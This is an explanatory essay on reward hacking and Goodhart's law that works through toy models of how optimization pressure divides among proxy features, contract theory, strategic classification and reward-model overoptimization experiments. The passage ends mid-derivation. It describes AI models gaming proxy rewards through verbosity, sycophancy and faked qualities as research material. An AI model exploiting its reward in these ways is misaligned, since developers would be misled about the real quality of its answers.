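# Does concentrating optimization on a few features speed up or slow down proxy exploitation?

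## How optimization pressure divides among features

Proxy exploitation happens when a person, institution or machine optimizes a measurable stand-in for a goal, and the gains come from errors in the stand-in without advancing the goal. The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers also call the problem reward hacking or specification gaming. It is well known that strong pressure on a flawed measure can backfire. It is less clear whether exploitation comes sooner, faster or in a worse form when the pressure is concentrated on a few features than when the same pressure is spread over many.

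Suppose a school district wants children to understand mathematics. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the district sets a yearly test and pays teachers a bonus for high scores. Understanding is the true objective, and the test score is the proxy that the district rewards instead. The features are the aspects of a lesson that can affect the score, such as how clearly the teacher explains fractions, how many past papers the class works through, and how long it spends on tricks for ruling out wrong answers. The size of the bonus sets the optimization pressure, meaning how hard the district pushes on the proxy. A small bonus might lead teachers to explain more clearly and assign a few more past papers, but a large one could lead them to spend the whole spring on past papers, which would raise scores without improving understanding.

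Developers of chat assistants have the same difficulty. They want correct and useful answers, but in bulk they can only collect people's opinions about which of two answers is better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one feature that gets into the score this way, an assistant's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. If the people who compare answers favour the ones that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score, and training can produce more of it at the expense of correctness. To detect this, experimenters need some measure of the true objective. They usually use a stronger evaluator's rating, which they call the gold score.

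### Pushing on a reward model

The proxy in many AI cases is a reward model, a neural network that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit the network so that the gap between the two scores predicts the choice. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the assistant to score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this reward "at best a proxy objective".

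The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the assistant unchanged. The developer samples n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means more optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant's policy, which is the probability that the assistant gives each possible answer. It samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely.

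One version of reinforcement learning recurs in recent experiments: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced it with its DeepSeekMath work and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO draws a group of answers to one prompt and grades each against the others. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is

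advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. Older methods need a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be, but this method does not.

Researchers mostly compare amounts of optimization pressure using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The divergence is zero for identical policies, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 2.5 nats for 32 draws and 5.9 for a thousand.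 Each further nat therefore requires almost three times as many draws.

KL is a convenient measure of how far a policy has moved, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using it to compare optimization methods. A policy can drift far in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with three worthless answers. The starting policy gives each a one-in-three chance, and the proxy wrongly awards a point to the second. A policy that has moved 0.280 nats towards the first answer averages 0.15 undeserved points, while one that has moved only 0.013 nats towards the second averages 0.40. The direction of optimization pressure therefore matters as well as the amount, which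 is why its division among features is relevant.

### What "concentrated" and "faster" can mean

"Concentrated optimization" can refer to quite different situations. Sometimes it means optimizing a narrow proxy, one that counts only a few of the features that matter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes this as compression, in which the evaluator reduces a rich set of values to a crude score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score.

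A proxy can also count many features while the optimizer works mostly on some of them. This uneven pressure arises when some features are easier to move than others, and it makes the number of features a poor guide to where the effort goes. Wang and colleagues expect policies to drift towards verbosity and deferential formatting because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

The remaining sense concerns the evaluators. A developer may use five judges instead of one, hoping that their mistakes cancel, but Wahi points out that a panel can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing. If all five judges share an error, the optimizer can exploit it just as it could with one judge, and all the optimization pressure can go toward that error.

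"Faster" is equally ambiguous. It may mean that the true objective stops rising after less optimization pressure. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold when the optimizer selects among sampled answers. "Faster" may also mean that the true objective falls more steeply after its peak, or that the final loss is larger, however long that takes.

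An earlier onset of decline does not have to come with a larger fall in true value. Wahi compares two proxies on the same set of five possible answers. The first overrates two rare and poor answers. Under best-of-n, the average true value rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68, which his figures put at eight draws, and then falls towards 0.10 as the number of draws grows. The second proxy overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, and the true value falls from the second draw onwards and approaches zero. The fall from the peak is smaller with the second proxy, 0.31 against 0.58, because the true value never rises above its starting point.

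Concentration and speed each have three senses, which makes nine versions of the question. The answer may differ between versions, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a narrow proxy could make the decline start early without making it steep, and an error shared among judges could increase the final loss without much changing when the decline starts.

### A model with two features

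In a small model, we can calculate exactly how optimization pressure divides among the features a proxy counts. Suppose that under the starting policy, the features of an answer are independent and each is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The proxy is a weighted sum of these features, each with its own weight w. The task is to find the policy with the highest average proxy score within a fixed KL budget.

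Khalaf and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both build on a well-known general solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(λ × score) and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Here λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as λ grows they concentrate on the high-scoring answers.

For a bell curve this multiplication has a simple effect. Measure a feature x from its starting average, so that its density is proportional to e^(−x²/2s²). The feature adds wx to the score, so the policy multiplies this density by e^(λwx). Completing the square in the exponent gives a density proportional to e^(−(x − λws²)²/2s²), which is the same bell curve, exactly as wide as before, with its centre moved by λws². Moving a bell curve by a distance d costs d²/2s² nats. For each feature, then,

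shift = λ × w × s²

KL spent = ½ × λ² × w² × s²

Since λ is the same for all features, each feature's share of the budget depends only on its w²s², which is the variance it contributes to the score. The budget therefore goes to whatever makes ordinary answers score differently. A feature that never varies receives nothing, however large its weight. Shapira and colleagues find a similar pattern for features that are either present or absent. If a fraction p of the starting answers has the feature, the change scales with p(1 − p), which is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none of the answers have it.

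The proxy now has two features, substance and length. Substance has weight 1 and standard deviation 1. Length has weight 0.5 and standard deviation 4; if one unit is 25 words, a typical answer is about 100 words longer or shorter than average. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats length as the standard example of a feature that reward models overvalue. With a budget of 2.5 nats, roughly equivalent to 32 draws, λ is exactly 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

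| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | w²s² | Share of KL budget | Shift at 2.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | +1 |
| Length | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 80% | +8 |

Substance counts for twice as much as length on the scorecard, yet length takes up four times as much of the KL budget. The score rises by 5 points, of which 4 come from an extra 200 words. If the designer had left length out, the same 2.5 nats would have raised substance by √5, or 2.24 units. With length included, substance rises by 1 unit, 45% as much. Making up the difference through optimization pressure alone would take five times the KL, which for best-of-n means going from 32 draws to several hundred thousand.

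In this model, any method that selects on the score alone, including best-of-n, gives the same split, moving length by eight units for every unit of substance. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the whole score without changing the proportions, so length still accounts for 80% of the variance within a typical group at the start of training.

So far extra length has been useless but harmless, and the true objective has only risen more slowly than it could have. Suppose instead that each unit of length costs the reader c units of substance. At pressure λ substance has gained λ and length has gained 8λ, so the true objective has changed by

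λ × (1 − 8c)

If c is above 1/8, the true objective falls from the first step. At c = 0.2, a budget of 2.5 nats leaves the answers 0.6 units worse than no optimization, while the score still rises by 5. The bracketed term is the covariance between the true objective and the proxy under the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under a small amount of pressure, any bounded behaviour first moves in the direction of its covariance with the reward, and this result is not limited to normal distributions.

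By the same arithmetic, averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that differ between judges but not errors they share. Suppose four judges score substance correctly, but each also overrates one other feature with weight 0.5 and deviation 4. If all four overrate length, length still takes 80% of the budget after averaging. If each overrates a different feature, averaging cuts each faulty weight to 0.125. The four errors together then take 50% of the budget, and substance gains 71% of what it would with no error.

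If features vary independently, as assumed here, optimizing a narrow proxy leaves any feature with zero weight unchanged. But when features compete for limited time, money or words, increasing the ones in the proxy can reduce those it omits.

### Why the curve turns

In the model, the true objective is linear in λ, so it either rises throughout or falls throughout. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so there are four possible shapes: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise and then a fall, or a fall and then a rise. With two bell curves and a weighted sum, the model can produce only the first two.

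Gao and colleagues also show that if a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the pressure divides between the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances, and the gold score keeps rising with the proxy. In their experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so they conclude that another mechanism must have been involved.

Harm may grow faster than the shift that causes it. A little extra length barely matters, but a lot makes an answer useless. Suppose the harm is proportional to the square of the shift, at 1/8 of a unit of substance per squared standard deviation. At pressure λ, length has moved 2λ standard deviations, so the net change in the true objective is λ − λ²/2. The true objective peaks at 2.5 nats with a gain of half a unit, returns to its starting level at 10 nats, and then falls below it. The proxy rises linearly with λ throughout.

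According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect, but errors whose extremes follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. Shapira and colleagues describe a related case in which rare answers with extremely high scores reverse the direction in which a behaviour drifts as optimization pressure increases.

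*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures into four classes. In regressional failure, selecting for a high score also selects for the proxy's error, so the goal comes out lower than the score would predict. In extremal failure, selection leads to unusual cases where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal failure, intervening on the proxy, or on something that links it to the goal, breaks the connection between them. In adversarial failure, another party exploits the use of the proxy to pursue its own aims.

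In the two-feature model, the loss of substance to harmless length is a regressional failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. The turn in the curve is an extremal failure. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to explain most of the decline they measured, though their experiments do not isolate it.

Concentration affects these two kinds of failure differently. Suppose length is replaced with sixteen small habits, such as bullet points, bold type or a compliment at the start, each with weight 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Each habit contributes 0.25 to the variance of the score, so together they contribute 4, as length did. They take up the same 80% of the budget and leave substance with the same 45%. Regressional failure therefore depends on the total variance the faulty features contribute, not on how many there are.

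Each feature shifts less when the pressure is spread over more of them. At 2.5 nats, length shifts by two standard deviations, while each of the sixteen habits shifts by half of one. Suppose a shift of one standard deviation does the same harm in any of these features. If harm is proportional to the shift, the habits together do four times as much harm as length, because their shifts add up to eight standard deviations and length's is only two. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the two cases are equal, because KL also grows with the square. If harm grows with the fourth power, length does sixteen times as much harm as all the habits together. Concentrating the pressure on one faulty feature is therefore worse only where harm grows faster than the square of the shift, as it does for a reader who tolerates long answers up to a point and then stops reading.

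## A proxy that leaves out some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how far the features a proxy omits can fall when all features compete for the same limited resources.

### Driving omitted attributes to the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Raising any attribute uses resources, and a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives an optimizer a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The optimizer then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy score as high as the constraint allows.

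Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the optimizer has stopped while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that could be used to increase a counted attribute and raise the proxy score, so the optimizer would not have stopped. The argument holds for any number of omitted attributes, however much the person values them. Cows similarly lost fertility when breeders selected for milk alone.

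Reaching the floor may be harmless if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of true value, however low, the set of possible states at or above it must be closed and bounded (compact). Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

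Even at the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, the optimizer can raise the score further by trading some of an omitted attribute for more of a counted one. The highest scores therefore lie outside the acceptable region, and an optimizer that keeps raising the score must leave it. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value, so a trade that was worthwhile at first becomes a bad one.

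Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers count only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. When the system optimizes these two, starting from a feed with high diversity and well-being, the true objective rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value. In simulations of all six possible pairs of counted attributes, the true objective ended lower than it began.

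If the proxy is a plain sum, the two counted attributes finish at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. An even split among all four would give 5 each and a total of 20. A proxy that counted one attribute would end at 10 and one that counted three would end at 17.3, so the final loss shrinks with each attribute the designers add. The loss is also limited in this example because the constraint squares each attribute, so pushing one below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it.

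The theorems leave open whether a narrow proxy does its damage faster. Suppose four attributes start at zero and share a fixed total, and each contributes 1 − e^(−x) to the true objective, where x is its level. Gains level off at 1 while losses accelerate, which satisfies the condition for unlimited damage. If the proxy counts one attribute and the optimizer moves six units to it, two from each of the others, the true objective falls by about 18. If the proxy counts three attributes and the optimizer moves six units to them from the fourth, the true objective falls by about 400, because all six units come from a single attribute.

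If every attribute has a floor of −6, the optimizer with the broad proxy can do no further harm, while the one with the narrow proxy can continue until the loss reaches about 1,200. The narrow proxy ends with the larger loss, but the broad one does more harm for the same amount of resources moved.

One remedy is to stop the optimizer from affecting the omitted attributes. Every gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The person builds it from the J attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, lets the optimizer run briefly, and then chooses again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this steadily improves the outcome until the most valuable attributes are equally worth increasing, as long as the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared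 with the updates.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state with a proxy that counts only two attributes at a time, the one with the most value per unit of resources and the one with the least. Very concentrated optimization can therefore be harmless if the other attributes stay fixed and the optimization keeps shifting between attributes. However, the person has to know how valuable every attribute currently is, including those like community well-being that the designers left out because they were hard to measure.

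### Paying for measurable work

Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who pays for measured results and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times the measured result. The worker weighs the expected wage against the cost of effort and the risk from noisy measurement.

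One of their examples is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate for test results is

bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + noise term)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on teaching basic skills and thinking, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ measures how quickly effort on thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so the noise term is zero, and that B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus rate is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The employer should pay no bonus for basic skills, even though they are valuable and perfectly measured, because a bonus would draw too much effort away from thinking. If the two kinds of teaching made each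 other easier, C₁₂ would be negative and the best bonus would be higher than if they were unrelated.

Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the incentive for one activity when competing activities are hard to measure. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners care about delays, but they also care about courtesy and attention to detail, which they cannot easily write into a contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee is best in this case, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that the contractor will willingly do some work without a bonus. Without the second assumption, a contractor on a flat fee would make no effort.

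Employers can also divide tasks by how easy they are to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two workers, one should do all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all those that are hard to measure. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives, since that worker has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. This only works for tasks that can be separated, so a factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for care when the same person makes each item.

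Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it even when they have a strong incentive to increase current sales. A manager with the same sales incentive would not have that reason.

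### Predicting where effort goes

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. Its five axioms are that quality has several dimensions, an evaluation covers only some of them, agents respond to what the evaluation rewards, effort is limited, and tools interact. The last axiom means that adding tools to an agent also adds new ways for its work to go well or badly.

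They treat an agent's behaviour as a mixture of pursuing reward and pursuing what the designer wants. The alignment gap, a, is the share that goes to reward. If a quality has true weight w and reward weight r, the agent behaves as if the quality had

effective weight = a × r + (1 − a) × w

For an unrewarded quality, r is zero, so the effective weight is (1 − a) × w. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by w, so every unrewarded quality has an index of 1 − a, the lowest of any quality. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into these qualities than the designer would want, and normally puts in less. Developers can compute the index before they release a system, because they can estimate r by checking how a reward model's score changes with small changes in each quality.

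Suppose five qualities are equally valuable, with w = 1 each, and the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has one unit of effort and an alignment gap of 0.5. The reward weights and the true weights both add up to 5. The best allocation puts 0.2 units of effort on each quality, for a total output of 5 × √0.2 ≈ 2.236.

At the agent's own optimum, it can gain nothing by shifting effort between qualities, so the marginal gain from effort must be the same for all five. That gain is the quality's effective weight divided by 2√effort, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight.

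If all the reward weight goes to one quality, its effective weight is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, while each of the other four has 0.5. The squared weights are 9 for the rewarded quality and 0.25 for each of the others, which add up to 10, so the rewarded quality gets 90% of the effort and each of the others gets 2.5%. Total output is √0.9 + 4 × √0.025 = 1.581, which is 29.3% below the best.

If the designer spreads the reward evenly over four qualities, each has a reward weight of 1.25 and an effective weight of 1.125, while the fifth still has an effective weight of 0.5. The squares of the effective weights now add up to 5.3125, so each rewarded quality gets 23.8% of the effort and the fifth gets 4.7%. Total output is 4 × √0.238 + √0.047 = 2.169, only 3.0% below the best.

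| Qualities rewarded equally | Effort on each rewarded quality | Effort on each unrewarded quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 3.6% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 20% | – | 0% |

In every case, an unrewarded quality gets less than a quarter of the 20% it should get. Omitted qualities fare almost as badly under a broad proxy as under a narrow one, and the broad proxy loses less value mainly because it omits fewer qualities.

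The loss also depends on how evenly the designer spreads the reward. Putting reward weights of 4.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on four qualities loses 24% of the value, more than rewarding two qualities equally does. The effective weights always add up to 5 in this example, so the loss depends only on the sum of their squares, a standard measure of concentration.

A rewarded quality with an index above 1 does not always get too much effort, although Wang and Huang also state that it does. With reward weights of 3.9 on one quality, 1.1 on another and none on the rest, the quality with 1.1 has an index of 1.05 but gets only 14% of the effort, because the more heavily rewarded one gets 76%. The index is more reliable for ranking equally valuable qualities.

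The example also supports the advice to weaken incentives. If the designer can reward only one quality, cutting its reward weight from 5 to 1 reduces the loss from 29% to 5%. Removing the reward would eliminate the loss, but only because Wang and Huang's agent always uses all its effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker may work harder for a bonus, so the employer has a reason to accept some distortion.

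Wang and Huang argue that evaluations of tool-using agents leave out a larger share of what matters as the agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 qualities and a hundred tools give 5,050. A developer who checks two qualities per tool would cover 36% of them with ten tools and 4% with a hundred. Coverage falls towards zero whenever the number of qualities checked grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

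They conclude that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but their earlier proof shows only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion. In the five-quality example, rewarding two qualities equally loses less value than rewarding four unequally. The new qualities would also have to matter, because neglecting a few thousand trivial ones would lose the designer little value.

### When features are cheap to fake

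Wang and Huang's results depend on more than the axioms they call undeniable. For example, they argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, but such a score can respond to many qualities at once. In their own model, a score that gave every quality its correct weight would cause no distortion.

A more important assumption is that the evaluation measures each rewarded quality correctly. In the effective-weight formula, an agent can earn more points for accuracy only by being more accurate, but real measures are easier to fool. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. They note that their model can include this kind of manipulation. The best incentive then balances the effort wasted on manipulation against the genuine work the incentive encourages.

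Suppose the agent in the five-quality example can fake one of the four rewarded qualities. Faking produces nothing of value, but it earns k times as many points as the same effort spent on the real quality. Only the reward-seeking part of the agent's behaviour responds to those points, so faking has an effective weight of 0.5 × 1.25 × k. At k = 1, the loss rises from 3% to 6%. At k = 4, faking takes 54% of the effort and the loss reaches 34%, which is more than the loss from rewarding a single quality that the agent cannot fake. If the designer drops the fakeable quality and rewards only the other three, the loss is 7%, so dropping it is better once k is above about 1.15.

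The field of strategic classification studies how people adapt to decision rules in this way. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) introduced a general model in which one player chooses a rule and the other can then alter its own features at a cost. The paper gives the example of school admissions that consider the number of books in a family's home. Books are cheap, so parents could fill an attic with ones that nobody reads. In experiments on real data, rules designed to anticipate gaming were more accurate than standard ones, even when there was only a little of it.

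Some adaptation, however, is real improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) models a bank that approves a loan if a weighted sum of an applicant's features exceeds a threshold. Each feature has a cost per unit of increase, and a loan is worth 1 to every applicant. Applicants become more creditworthy by raising some features, for instance by taking a money-management course, but raising others, for instance by moving spending between credit cards, only improves the score.

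An applicant who gains by adapting changes only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost. Suppose the course has weight 2 and costs 1 per unit, while moving card spending has weight 1 and costs 0.25 per unit. The ratios are 2 and 4, so everyone who adapts moves card spending. The cost per unit stays constant in this model, so applicants have no reason to spread their effort. A rule could count fifty features and still lead applicants to change only one, much as easy checklist items can absorb effort in training.

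If the feature with the highest ratio is a genuine improvement, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the bank should use the true standard of creditworthiness. If it is a form of gaming, the bank can raise the threshold by the most that anyone can gain from it, which is 4 points in this example. The bank then approves exactly those who were already creditworthy, but nobody has a reason to take the course. Lowering the weight on card spending below 0.5, or dropping it, would redirect effort to the course. The bank would have to weigh that benefit against any useful information about existing creditworthiness that it gave up.

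The same trade-off arises in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses. Insurers have responded by recording more diagnoses and more severe ones. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission expected this practice to cost an extra $40 billion in 2025. In 2024, officials removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the payment formula to make it less sensitive to the practice.

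In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) find that dropping features only because they are easy to manipulate is generally a mistake, since they may carry information the formula needs. Dropping such a feature works well when a related feature carries much of the same information and is harder to manipulate. If the remaining features are all about equally easy to manipulate, it is often better to keep them and reduce their weights. In a simulation based on documented coding patterns, a formula that removed the ten diagnosis groups that contributed most to the problem was less accurate than one that kept some of them.

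Dropping a feature helps in their model because officials can only shrink all the weights together, using a single setting. If they could choose each weight separately, they would never gain by dropping a feature, since they could set its weight to zero. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, prove more generally that a decision-maker who commits to a rule before others respond never does worse by having more rules to choose from.

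Without that commitment, having fewer rules to choose from can be better. In one of Handina and Mazumdar's examples, people object to a system using certain protected features, and some of them supply random data if it does. Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question and makes errors 10% of the time without those features. If using them would make more than 20% of the data random, the system is certain to do better without them. Removing the features makes a promise to ignore them credible, because a system that still had them and kept updating its rule would use them whenever they improved its predictions.

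A firm can keep a useful feature by checking for faking. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that chooses how much weight to give each feature, how likely it is to detect faking in that feature, and how heavily to penalize it. How easily people can game a feature then depends partly on the firm's own checks. In the five-quality example, audits that reduced k from 4 to 1 would cut the loss from 34% to 6%. That is slightly better than the 7% loss from dropping the feature, before counting the cost of the audits.

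## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a learned reward model

Wang and Huang's agent faces a known list of qualities with known weights, but nobody can fully list the properties of an answer that raise its score under a learned reward model. Researchers therefore study these models by experiment, optimizing against one and measuring how the gold score changes.

### Measuring the rise and fall

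Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements. Each curve needed far more gold judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

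They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's answers average zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With thirty draws it was a sentence about stirring liquid (−0.15), and with a hundred, a description of a tornado (−0.34). The proxy scores for these three answers were 0.23, 0.65 and 0.90. With 30,000 draws the top answer was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Gold scores are this erratic on single questions,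 and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the averages. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. Both differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near zero, because its slope is infinite there, but the alternatives the team tried fit the data worse.

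The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the height is βd. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the values below are only illustrative.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
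|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.25 | 16.4 nats | 1.01 | 122 nats |

For best-of-n, 4 nats takes about 147 draws and 16 nats about 24 million, so few developers would ever see the whole gain disappear, but they could easily pass the peak.

With α fixed, doubling β in the best-of-n formula cuts the KL at the peak to a quarter and halves the peak's height. It also doubles the loss at any given distance d beyond the peak. In this formula, an earlier onset therefore comes with a steeper fall, but in general one can occur without the other, as with Wahi's two proxies.

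Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal failure on unusual answers. They link regressional failure to α, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score. In the two-feature model, spreading the same faulty variance over more features could change only the extremal loss, so any effect of concentration on learned reward models should appear mainly in β.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods, and the trend was smooth enough to predict the peak for other sizes. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so all the improvement came from the smaller β. In the illustrative case, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and makes it 46% higher.

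More preference data also helped. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same data did not change the gold score, but using four times as much new data improved it substantially.

A larger, more capable policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner, at least across the two sizes tested. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

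Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward, hoping to keep the policy where the proxy is reliable. In these experiments, the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. At any given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

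Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning moves further from it at every step. Without a KL penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This slowness offers little protection, because the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but later reached a higher peak gold score.

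Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up, dividing the run into k equal stages adds β × d × log k to the gold score. The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. More stages can't keep adding to the score indefinitely, because the formula fails for very short stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. The approach resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy before the optimizer pursues it too far.

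All these results measure the distance between a proxy and a gold model, which is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. The curves would not show any error the two models share.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no pattern for the amount of data as clean as the one for reward-model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

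They model a large pool of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy has to choose a relevant answer, and all it has to go on is the outcome of the M comparisons. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

As in the two-feature model, moving a bell curve by K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K), which gives the part with K.

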